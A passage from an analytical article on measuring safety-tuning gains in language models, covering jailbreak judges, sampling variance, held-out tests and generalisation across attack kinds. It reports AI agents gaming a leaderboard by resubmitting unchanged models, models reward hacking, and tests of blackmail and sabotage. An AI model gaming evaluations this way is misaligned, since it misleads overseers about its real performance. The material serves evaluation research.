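$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

An evaluation has to measure the judge's error rates again after tuning. Applying the old rates to the second row would give a true rate of 0.15 instead of 0.30, falsely suggesting that harm had halved. Even when the error rates stay the same, a real gain looks smaller than it is, much as false alarms can hide differences between systems in AILuminate. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20, a true fall of ten points is measured as seven.

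Tuning is likely to change the judge's error rates. Before tuning, a model might respond to a harmful request with a long, rambling discussion that is useless to anyone, which a judge flags because it stays on topic. After tuning, it might give a two-sentence refusal, which almost any judge classifies correctly. The ASR falls even though neither response is harmful.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work in which two judges often misclassified a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare with other models. They also note that the HarmBench team measured lower ASRs when models wrote longer responses. Extra text at the end rarely makes a harmful response harmless, so they suspect that the judge's error rate changes with length. Judges can also misclassify incoherent responses.

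Tuning could also make a judge miss more harm, as in the third row, especially when the same judge supplies the training reward. Training then favours any response the judge accepts, including harmful ones it misses.

### How accurate the judges are

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges with human labels on two sets of responses to jailbreaks. JailbreakQR has 400 responses from four models, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini and leaves out refusals, so its cases are harder to classify. Five of the judges run on a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five. The sixth judge, HarmBench's, is a standalone classifier.

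JADES splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It did best on both sets, agreeing with the human labels on 92.3% of JailbreakQR and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongReject's judge came second, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives one overall verdict, agreed on 85.5% of JailMeter-Eva.

The 85.5% doesn't separate false alarms from missed jailbreaks, but Mu's other percentages do. People had labelled 73 of the 330 responses as successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's judge flagged 85, of which 30 were false alarms, and missed 18 real successes. Its ASR would be 25.8%, fairly close to the true 22.1%, because the two kinds of error largely cancelled. They might not cancel for another model, or for the same model after tuning.

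Even the best judge can overstate the ASR when harmful responses are rare. If a tuned model gave harmful responses 2% of the time and JADES made errors at the rates it did on JailMeter-Eva, the measured ASR would be about 5.6%, and two-thirds of the flagged responses would be false alarms. The problem should be smaller for a model that mostly gives plain refusals, which are easier to judge, but a very low measured ASR still depends as much on the judge's errors as on the model's behavior.

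Mu's ranking calls for some caution. The researchers who developed JADES also introduced JailbreakQR, and the two may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as success. JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva, which was introduced with a rival judge, so that result is better evidence. Both sets are small and English-only. Neither pairs responses from a model before and after safety tuning, so the comparison can't show how much tuning changes a judge's errors.

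Han and Takahashi found that relying on a single judge could reverse the sign of a safety gain. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports a similar case, comparing unsafe rates for the base Olmo 3 model and a version that had further reinforcement learning on general tasks. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the judge, the rate rose from 50% to 67%, but it fell from 28% to 21% with Claude Opus and from 33% to 31% with a GPT model. Opus sometimes declined to grade responses on sensitive subjects such as chemical weapons, and the researchers excluded those responses, which may account for part of the difference.

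Each judge was consistent when it graded the same response again. Opus gave the same label 99% of the time, but it agreed with Haiku on only 87% of responses. Taking the majority label from several gradings by the same judge will therefore do little to correct its systematic errors.

### The same prompt, a different response

A model can refuse a request once and comply the next time, so a result based on one response per prompt depends heavily on chance. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, sampled ten responses from each of 20 open models to each of 10,329 prompts. They summarised the judge's scores, which run from 0 to 1, by their mean and maximum. The mean shows how far a prompt weakens the model's safeguards in general, and the maximum shows the score of the most harmful of the ten responses. A prompt that gets nine refusals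 and one fully harmful response has a mean of 0.1 and a maximum of 1. Safety tuning could lower the mean a great deal without changing the maximum.

The VibeThinker experiment shows how misleading a single response can be. The researchers tuned VibeThinker-3B separately with three methods. Their own method, ESPG, repeatedly makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores their responses, and moves the model's weights toward those of the better copies while pulling the weights back toward their starting values. ES is the same method without the pull, and GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning. The researchers then tested the original model and the three tuned models on 200 harmful prompts.

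At first, one response was generated per prompt by always choosing the most probable next token, and this was done twice. Later, eight responses were generated per prompt with some randomness. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses, using the majority of five gradings for the second run.

| Model | First run, one response | Second run, one response | Eight responses |
|---|---|---|---|
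| Original | 7.0 | 10.0 | 15.4 |
| ES | 12.5 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| ESPG | 5.5 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| GRPO | 10.0 | 5.5 | 15.2 |

GRPO seemed to make the model less safe in the first run and was the best method in the second. With eight responses per prompt, GRPO made almost no difference. A team that did only the second run could have reported that GRPO nearly halved the unsafe rate.

Always choosing the most probable token should give the same response every time, and STAR-1's evaluation relied on that setting. In practice, rounding differences can change one token, which may change everything after it. At most one response in 100 was identical in the two runs. The judge was not the main cause, because its five gradings of the same text all agreed 98.7% of the time.

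### Eight responses and a confidence interval

The final test of ESPG used 1,600 responses from each model. With ESPG, the unsafe rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, a drop of 5.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.6). ES and GRPO showed no clear gain because their intervals included zero, ranging from a fall of 3.9 points to a rise of 0.4 for ES and from a fall of 1.9 to a rise of 1.6 for GRPO.

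To calculate the intervals, the researchers drew 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between the models. They did this 5,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. Each time they drew a prompt, they kept all its responses from every model together. The same prompts tend to be difficult for different models, so comparing the models prompt by prompt removes much of that shared variation.

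Treating the 1,600 responses as independent would make the interval too narrow. If $p_i$ is the chance of an unsafe response to prompt $i$, the variance of the average rate over $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right).$$

Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the variance among responses to the same prompt, not the variance between prompts. Suppose 15% of responses are unsafe and half of the variance for a single response comes from differences between prompts. With 200 prompts, the standard error is 2.5 points with one response each and 1.9 points with eight, and it can't fall below 1.8 however many responses are sampled. Using 1,600 different prompts with one response each takes the same number of responses as eight for each of 200 prompts, but reduces the standard error to 0.9 points. Repeated responses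 are most useful when good prompts are scarce or when the evaluation measures what happens over several tries.

The interval doesn't cover variation between training runs, since the researchers trained each method only once. They had also checked earlier versions on the same 200 prompts. Their test of harmless prompts counted a refusal as safe, so they didn't properly measure over-refusal.

The most serious weakness is that Claude Opus 4.8 both supplied the training reward and judged the final test, using nearly the same criteria. If the true rate had stayed at 10% and the judge's TPR at 0.90, a drop in its FPR from 7.1% to 1.0% would explain the entire gain. A change that large seems unlikely but not impossible. Compliance with SORRY-Bench's prompts, as scored by that benchmark's own judge, fell from 38.5% to 19.0%. That judge played no part in the training, but the settings for the two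 measurements may not have matched, so this is only moderate support. ESPG probably made this model safer, but the size of the gain is less certain than the interval suggests.

### What better practice costs

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, make sure that the quantities they compare are comparable, check that complying with each test prompt would be harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. For safety tuning, this last recommendation means reporting the judge's error rates separately for the model before and after tuning.

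Defining the quantity takes almost no effort, and two people can read a few hundred prompts in about a day. Repeated sampling takes more resources. The eight-response test of VibeThinker and its three tuned versions needed 6,400 responses and up to 12,800 gradings, since the judge assessed the full response and the final answer separately. Angell and colleagues generated and graded about two million responses. The VibeThinker researchers kept no record of what their judge cost, so other teams can't use their study to set a budget.

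Measuring the judge's errors takes the most human work. To estimate an FPR of about 5% to within two percentage points, a team needs human labels for roughly 460 safe responses from before tuning and another 460 from after. It also needs enough harmful responses to estimate the TPR, and these may be hard to find once a model rarely gives them. With three people labelling each response, as in JailbreakQR, the safe responses alone require more than 2,700 judgments. A smaller sample can still be enough to detect a large change, such as the fall in FPR from 0.20 to 0.05 in the example above.

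Saving every response and label takes few resources and lets a team change the number of tries or the judge later without running the model again. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the existing records weren't detailed enough. The released records of VibeThinker's eight-response test contain the labels but not the response text, so other researchers can recalculate the unsafe rates but can't check them with a different judge.

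## A retuned Gemma 4: development score and held-out score

Using one test many times can distort a safety score, as can a judge's mistakes and chance. Developers usually make many versions of a model, score each one and keep the best, so part of the best version's score comes from luck on those particular questions. To get an unbiased score, they need a held-out set of test items that they don't use for training or for choosing among versions. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* describes the split between training and test data as perhaps the most important rule in machine learning.

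Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, kept such a set for an experiment on Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. They started from an "abliterated" copy, which someone had altered so that it almost never refused. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model working as a coding agent, 12 hours and a server with one GPU to make this copy safe again while keeping it useful.

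The agent wrote example conversations and trained Gemma on them with supervised fine-tuning. In one example, a user wants to tell a client that a repair is finished when nobody has started it. The assistant declines, explains that this would mislead the client, and writes an honest update instead. Each attempt, or candidate, began with a new LoRA adapter on the stripped model, so the agent could use what it had learned from earlier candidates but couldn't continue training them. It finally chose candidate C53, trained on 1,098 distinct conversations, with some repeated for a total of 3,230.

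### The score and its limits

The test questions came from XSTest and StrongReject, without the biological and medical ones, which might have triggered safeguards. The agent could test candidates any number of times on a development set of 338 questions. Skye and Eam used the other 337 only after the agent had committed to a candidate. GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, graded the answer to each question three times. The combined score averages the three grades and has five parts, each running from 0 to 1.

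| Part | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| H | Avoiding harmful assistance |
| B | Avoiding refusals of harmless requests |
| R | Avoiding harmful assistance and giving a valid reason |
| U | Helping within the permitted boundaries |
| D | Choosing the right kind of response |

Regardless of its score, a candidate was ineligible if, compared with the stripped model, it gave more harmful assistance, refused over five percentage points more of the harmless requests, or produced more harmful content on a predefined group of questions.

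The first limit is very lenient. The stripped model gave harmful assistance in 71% of judgments on the held-out set, so a candidate at 70% would have met it. The refusal limit is much stricter, because the stripped model refused no harmless requests on that set. None of the limits covers mathematics, coding or general knowledge, so the experiment can't show how much capability the model lost in retuning.

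### The held-out results

| Measure | Official Gemma | Stripped model | Retuned model (C53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 79.52 | 45.51 | 93.30 |
| Harmful assistance | 26 of 663 (3.9%) | 470 of 663 (70.9%) | 1 of 663 (0.2%) |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 8 of 348 (2.3%) | 0 of 348 (0%) | 25 of 348 (7.2%) |

Skye and Eam point out that C53 had the highest combined score but exceeded the five-point limit on refusals. If the rule had applied to the held-out set, C53 would have been ineligible and its score of 93.30 would not have counted. Whether a model stays within the limit also depends on the reference model. C53 refused 4.9 points more of the harmless requests than the official Gemma did, so it would have passed if measured against that model.

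The combined score overstates how much safer C53 is than the official model. The official Gemma avoided harmful assistance in 96% of judgments and avoided refusing in 98%. If H and B are those two rates, its combined score of 79.52 must come from much lower scores on R, U and D. The responses in the agent's training examples give a reason for declining and offer permitted help, which R and U reward, while Google had no reason to train for this score. Much of C53's 13.8-point lead therefore probably reflects how it declines requests rather than which ones it declines.

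C53 did 3.8 points better than the official model on harmful assistance and 4.9 points worse on over-refusal. On these two measures alone, it is the better model only if one point of over-refusal matters less than about 0.77 points of harmful assistance.

### 663 judgments, about 221 questions

Dividing 663 and 348 by three gives 221 and 116, which add up to the 337 held-out questions. The 663 judgments therefore appear to come from 221 harmful questions graded three times each, and regrading adds no new questions.

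The 25 refusal judgments could come from as few as nine questions. A model with a true refusal rate of exactly 5% would refuse nine or more of 116 harmless questions about 13% of the time, so the model could easily have exceeded the limit by chance. Treating the 348 judgments as independent would put that probability at about 5% and make the result look less like chance.

C53's low rate of harmful assistance is also less precise than a count of 1 in 663 would normally be, because the 663 judgments cover only 221 questions. One failure in 221 questions is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. C53 probably still helps with fewer requests of this kind than the official Gemma. The official model's 26 judgments of harmful assistance came from at least nine questions, compared with one for C53, and a split as uneven as nine to one would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

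### Why the best of many candidates looks too good

The label C53 suggests that the agent made at least 53 candidates. Suppose an agent makes 50 equally good candidates, each with a true score of 90%. On 338 questions, the standard error of a score is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/338}$, or 1.6 points. The highest of 50 independent scores is on average 2.25 standard errors above the true score, so the top-scoring candidate would score about 93.7% on the development set and about 90% on new questions.

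In general, if $K$ equally good candidates have a true score $\theta$ and a standard error $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] \approx \theta + a_K\,\sigma,$$

where $a_K$ is about 1.54 for ten candidates, 2.25 for 50 and 2.65 for 150. The inflation in the example would be 2.5 points with ten candidates and 4.3 with 150. Real candidates answer the same questions and start from the same model, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes the inflation smaller.

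Luck also matters less when the candidates really differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the expected share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that comes from luck is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}.$$

With $\sigma$ at 1.6 points, that is half the lead if $\tau$ is also 1.6, but only 9% if $\tau$ is 5.

C53's held-out score doesn't have this bias, because the agent chose C53 before anyone ran the held-out questions. C53's 47.8-point gain over the stripped model is also far too large to be luck.

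Trying many candidates also makes it more likely that one will meet a limit by luck, as with ReSI. If the development set has about 116 harmless questions, a candidate with a true refusal rate of 6% would pass a 5% limit about 30% of the time. C53 may therefore have met the limit on the development set by luck.

### Two halves of the same benchmarks

The design's main weakness is that the development and held-out questions come from the same two public benchmarks, so prompts that the same people wrote for the same purpose can appear in both sets. The held-out result is good evidence that C53 learned more than the answers to 338 particular questions, but it covers only similar questions, not unseen attacks.

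The held-out half was probably not entirely new to the agent either. XSTest and StrongReject had been public for years, so GPT-6.1 Sol, which wrote all of Gemma's training examples, may have been trained on both. The agent and the judge also come from OpenAI and may have similar standards for a good refusal, which would raise C53's marks for R, U and D in both halves.

Skye and Eam themselves recommend tests with unseen kinds of scenario, reviews by people as well as models, and trials on other models.

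### Anthropic's automated researchers: withholding a whole benchmark

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a much larger project of this kind at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ten include deception, complying with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, trained a model for about 30 minutes per method, and compared scores on a shared leaderboard. A revised version of the paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

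The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks, and the team withheld another. For jailbreaks, the agents worked on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and the team withheld StrongReject, which had a different kind of jailbreak and a different grading scheme. Withholding a separate benchmark is a harder test than splitting one in two. For some failures, though, the team couldn't find a separate benchmark and split one by subject. For privacy, for example, it withheld a benchmark's questions about the EU's data protection law.

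The withheld benchmark always tests the same mechanism as the others. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so success on the withheld deception benchmark doesn't imply that the model would lie less when instructed to lie.

On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. The team then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods for two further tests, one on larger models and one with Petri. In Petri, one model holds test conversations with another, and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that using the withheld benchmark to choose methods turned it into a validation set and left Petri as the real test. The selected methods improved on the untrained models in almost every Petri comparison.

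The team also checked whether a high leaderboard position predicts a good Petri score. The table gives Petri scores for four methods on each of two failures. A lower score is safer. Prompt injection means following instructions that someone has hidden in the material a model is processing.

| Leaderboard position | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
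| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that such small models may not be able to get much safer, or that the gains may continue too slowly to detect with four methods. Selection could also contribute, because luck inflates the top scores the most.

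### When the gain stays on one benchmark

In one follow-up experiment that bears directly on the Gemma result, Anthropic had three teams of agents work on jailbreaks in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Each team tried to raise the model's score on a single benchmark. In the HarmBench team, the typical agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap to a perfect score. The figure was 24.2% for the JailbreakBench team and 79.2% for the StrongReject team. On the benchmarks a team had not worked on, its winning method left the average score within three points of the untrained model's.

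A prompt-injection team had a similar result. Its winner closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the team had worked on, but on two others it closed the gap by only 2.0% and widened it by 11.9%, respectively.

StrongReject supplied many of the questions for both halves of the Gemma test, so a large gain on it might not carry over to other benchmarks. The comparison with Phi-4-mini isn't exact, because Phi-4-mini still had its original safety tuning, while the stripped Gemma lacked the much more basic habit of refusing. Restoring that habit might transfer better than a small refinement. Skye and Eam could check whether the gain carries over by running C53 on HarmBench.

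### Capability checks and the price of passing them

Anthropic's project had a capability check, which the Gemma experiment lacked. The evaluator tested every method on 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. It rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. Like any check for a significant drop, this one can miss larger drops when the samples are smaller.

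IFEval scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them. Every method still passed, because a drop generally had to exceed 11 to 13 points to fail. Each fall could be chance on its own, but if the training had no effect, the probability that all ten scores would fall is about one in a thousand. The true figure is somewhat higher because some of the cases share a starting model. Anthropic's public summary claims that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The paper makes the weaker claim that the check rules out a collapse in capabilities but does not rule out a smaller loss.

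Over-refusal had a larger effect on the results when the agents moved on to bigger models and tried to improve ten safety measures at once. In the run on GLM-4-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.61, while the highest-scoring method scored 48.02. The evaluator rejected the higher-scoring method because the resulting model refused too many harmless requests, and it rejected every method that scored between the two for the same reason. Methods that did not over-refuse therefore achieved less than half of the highest apparent safety gain.

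The winning method barely passed the limit on unjustified refusals. On a scale where 1 means no such refusals, its interval ran from 1.024 to 1.071, and the evaluator would have rejected it if the lower end had been above 1.024. The winner on a 72-billion-parameter model was almost as close to the limit. When extra refusals raise the safety score, a search for the highest score under a limit on refusals tends to end at that limit, where measurement error determines which methods pass.

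### How Anthropic states the gain

For each benchmark, the team calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method scores zero overall if it fails to improve on just one benchmark, but a method with a positive score can still do much better on some benchmarks than on others. The best sycophancy method scored 26.4% overall. It closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, so it must have closed about 8% on the third.

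Anthropic reports overall figures from 26% to 96% across the ten failures. These are development scores, because the agents were trying to raise them, and Chen and colleagues say that taking the best of roughly 150 methods biases them upwards. The results on the withheld benchmarks and Petri are less dramatic but are better evidence.

Selection also affects the comparison with human researchers. Anthropic's chart for deception shows automated researchers closing 85% of the gap and humans closing 20%. The 85% is an average of the best attempts from several runs, each with many attempts, while the 20% is an average of proposals from six people who could not revise them after seeing a score. On the same page, Anthropic describes Claude's best method as 20% better than the best human proposal, which puts that proposal between 62% and 71%.

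The team also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained model closed 65% of the gap, close to the released Opus 4.8's 72%. Sonnet 5 used Petri to choose among more than 50 solutions, so the 65% is also a development score, while the released model's 72% didn't come from that search.

### Selecting with a test and training against it

In the Gemma and Anthropic projects, agents used test scores to decide which candidate to keep and what to try next, but the scores never directly adjusted a model's weights. In the ESPG experiment on VibeThinker, the judge's verdicts were the training reward. There is a simple argument that using a test to select candidates misleads less than training a model against it.

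Suppose 20% of a developer's methods produce a safe model, and a test passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. The developer picks methods at random, discards each model that fails, and keeps the first that passes. The chance that this model is safe is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69.$$

Passing the test raises the chance that a model is safe from 20% to 69%, however many models the developer discards before finding one that passes. But if the developer trains every model to pass, and learning to pass is easier than becoming safe, the unsafe models will learn to pass and remain unsafe. Nearly every model will then pass, and each will still have about a 20% chance of being safe.

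Agents study the scores, copy the methods that worked and adjust them, which is a slower way of optimising for the test than training on it directly. A few scores per candidate give them much less to exploit than a training signal that adjusts every weight, but the single-benchmark experiments show that this can be enough. The prompt-injection team never trained on test items, yet nearly all of its gain was limited to the benchmark it had used for selection.

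Repeated testing weakens the argument further. If the test's errors are random, an unsafe model with a 10% chance of passing once has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. With ten tries for every model, a model that passes has only a 28% chance of being safe. Some of Anthropic's agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those involved this kind of resubmission. One agent called it "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported result.

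Selecting a safe model also requires a good test and some good candidates. If only 1% of methods produce a safe model, and safe models are just twice as likely to pass as unsafe ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being safe. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, describes two ways to show that an alignment test would catch a misaligned model. Researchers can check whether the model can fool the test, or plant bad behaviour in similar models and see whether the test detects it. Redwood argues that neither kind of evidence is strong for current tests.

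In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) worry that automated research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues reply that their project is safer to automate because it judges fixes by benchmarks chosen in advance. This is better than relying on someone's impression of the results, but people also choose the benchmarks, and an agent has no reason to fix a failure that no benchmark measures.

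Using several tests helps if their errors differ. In the 20% example, a model that passes one test has a 69% chance of being safe. If it also passes a second test with the same error rates and independent errors, the chance rises to 95%. If both tests miss the same unsafe models, the second adds nothing. The two halves of the Gemma test share their sources and their judge, so they probably miss many of the same failures. Petri is more independent of Anthropic's public benchmarks because it generates new scenarios, although another version of Claude runs and judges its conversations.

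## Unseen attacks, new prompts and adaptive attackers: does the gain extend?

The held-out set in the Gemma experiment contained new questions of a familiar kind. Real attackers can also use kinds of jailbreak that the model was never trained on, write requests very different from those in public benchmarks, or change their approach whenever it fails. A safety gain may hold for one of these changes and not another, so researchers have to test them separately.

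### AlphaSteer: how an average can fall without a general gain

In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a defence called AlphaSteer on Mistral 7B, an open model. As the model processes a prompt, AlphaSteer shifts the model's internal activations toward those that accompany a refusal, and it learns from examples which prompts need the shift. Like safety tuning, AlphaSteer learns from a limited set of attacks, though it isn't safety tuning in the strict sense because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

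The team trained AlphaSteer on one kind of jailbreak, then on two, three and six, and tested each version on all six kinds. The harm scores are means from StrongReject's grader, which gives 0 for a refusal and up to 100 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. Bold marks the kinds used in training. The means over all six kinds are calculated from the published scores.

| Kinds in training | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | FewShot | Mean, all six | Mean, unseen kinds |
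|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **8.78** | 35.78 | 27.13 | 38.47 | 41.26 | 18.80 | 28.4 | 32.3 |
| 2 | **8.12** | **1.89** | 24.39 | 37.45 | 38.38 | 16.67 | 21.2 | 29.2 |
| 3 | **8.43** | **1.52** | **4.21** | 35.66 | 36.72 | 16.38 | 17.2 | 29.6 |
| 6 | **8.22** | **1.84** | **3.40** | **7.77** | **7.20** | **6.75** | 5.9 | none left |

Training on three kinds of attack instead of one cut the overall mean by 40%, from 28.4 to 17.2. About 85% of that fall came from AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, the two kinds added to the training set. The mean over unseen kinds fell only from 32.3 to 29.6.

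The overall mean would fall even if AlphaSteer learned nothing general. If $k$ of the six kinds are in the training set, with a mean score of $s$ on those and $u$ on the rest, the overall mean is

$$M = \frac{k\,s + (6-k)\,u}{6}.$$

If $s$ stays at 5 and $u$ at 30, each kind added to the training set lowers $M$ by about four points. A team that published only $M$ could therefore show steady progress while the defence remained just as weak against every kind not in the training set.

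A smaller problem is that the published mean for unseen kinds of attack covers five kinds in the first row and only three in the third. PAIR, TAP and FewShot were unseen in all of the first three rows, and their mean fell from 32.8 to 30.8 to 29.6. So there was some general gain, but only about a tenth of the starting score.

When PAIR, TAP and FewShot were added to the training set, their mean dropped to 7.2, so these attacks are not simply too hard for AlphaSteer to handle.

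Chen and colleagues tested only one model and added the attacks in only one order. PAIR and TAP are similar methods, so training on one of them early might have helped with the other. The table also has no row for Mistral without AlphaSteer, so it doesn't show how much the first round of training helped against the other five kinds of attack. The team was also arguing for a rival method, which uses no jailbreak examples. It simulates the internal states that a successful jailbreak would produce and trains a small network to steer those states back toward refusal. This method kept attack success rates mostly below 5% across three models and the same six kinds of attack.

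That result is promising, but six attacks is a small sample. By the calculation used earlier for a test with no failures, a defence that stopped six kinds of attack drawn at random could still be beaten by up to 39% of all kinds, and one that stopped 30 could be beaten by up to 10%. Researchers also tend to test well-known attacks rather than a random sample, so even these bounds are probably too low for future attacks.

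### DARWIN: a gain on excluded families

More varied training can produce a larger gain on unseen attacks. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, trained a guard, a separate model that labels each prompt safe or unsafe before the language model answers it. Their guard started as Qwen3Guard 8B and went through 20 rounds of training. In each round, an automated attacker disguised harmful and harmless prompts in ways meant to make the current guard misjudge them, and the guard then trained on the results. The training minimised

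$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(G(\tilde{x}), y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(G(x), y)\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $\tilde{x}$ its disguised version, $y$ the correct label, $G$ the guard and $\ell$ a penalty for wrong labels. Over the 20 rounds, the attacker's stock of strategies grew from 50 to 200.

The team kept some families of attack out of the whole process, including the development of the attacker. They grouped attacks into families by how they work, not by their wording. They then applied 30 strategies from the held-out families to 100 harmful requests that were also new to the guard, removed near-duplicates, and tested every version of the guard on the same attacks.

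The guard let through 54% of these attacks in the version saved when its attacker had 50 strategies, and 26% in the version saved at 200. A guard whose attacker never got beyond 50 strategies let through 49% at the end of training, so longer training on the same attacks probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement. A guard whose attacker gained strategies but got no feedback from the current guard let through 38%. Both the variety of the attacks and the feedback therefore seem to matter, although the team lists only one random seed and the differences might vary between training runs.

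A guard can also catch more unseen attacks by flagging more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones. Qi and colleagues checked for this, and the final guard let through 97.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 80.0% of the harmless prompts in JBB-Behaviors. When they left disguised harmless prompts out of the training, the guard caught more harmful prompts but let through only 59.0% of the harmless ones in JBB-Behaviors. Neither test includes disguised harmless prompts, so we don't know how often the guard would block a harmless request that resembled an unseen attack.

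The guard still missed about a quarter of the excluded attacks. Some of those misses might do no harm, because the language model behind the guard can refuse a request the guard lets through.

### Beneficial traits: what "44 of 53" leaves out

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) reports a broad gain from training the language model itself. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with invented conversations used to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared this model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, which were built independently of the training data and covered subjects such as deception, safety and health.

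Counting improvements gives a tiny one the same weight as a large one. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the team found 30 significant improvements and three significant declines. The other 20 differences could be due to chance. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reported the 44 improvements but not how many changes were significant. For someone deciding whether to release the model, the three significant declines may matter more than several of the improvements.

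The average gain across all 53 evaluations was 9.1 percentage points. On the 16 evaluations with prompts derived from real use of OpenAI's products, the average gain was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 on the other 37. Scores on the product-based evaluations may have had less room to rise, but 3.6 points is probably the better guide to what users would notice.

The new model also refused more often than the baseline. Its refusal rate was 23.9% rather than 13.2% on the alignment evaluations, and 2.7% rather than 1.5% in everyday conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11 points. Refusals therefore can't explain most of the improvement, though nearly doubling them in everyday conversations is a real drawback.

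Finally, the 53 evaluations are not all independent, because several measure closely related behaviour, such as different forms of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The published error bars cover variation between test samples, but not between training runs. If one run happened to produce a more honest model, many of the scores would rise together.

The best evidence that the training generalises comes from a version that used only health conversations. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly, and got significantly worse on one. On a test with impossible coding tasks, the score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Another control kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. It did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, while training with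 the trait rewards improved seven. The gain seems to depend on what the training rewards, not just on the new conversations.

How far this counts as generalisation depends on what "a new kind of test" means. A medical question and a coding task look very different, but a tendency to be honest could improve the answers to both. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as part of their hypothesis. The training could then help on any test that depends on honesty but do little on others.

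They also tried a few fixed instructions meant to push the model into bad behaviour. One that encouraged bad medical guidance lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the new model's from 0.455 to about 0.336, a drop less than half as large. The new model's score also fell less after harmful fine-tuning, but for that test the team compared it with a model that had no reinforcement learning, so the benefit may not come from the beneficial traits.

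Other attempts at broad training have been less successful. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested an earlier stage of training, in which a model was trained on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. Both kinds of document led to about the same scores on realistic tests of chat and tool use.

### Training on near-copies of a test

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic compared narrow and broad training on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. Three tests put the model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases.

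The team first trained the model on about 10,000 situations built like the ones in the tests, keeping only examples in which the assistant behaved well. The rate fell to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%. But on a separate automated audit, training on test-like situations did not reduce misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

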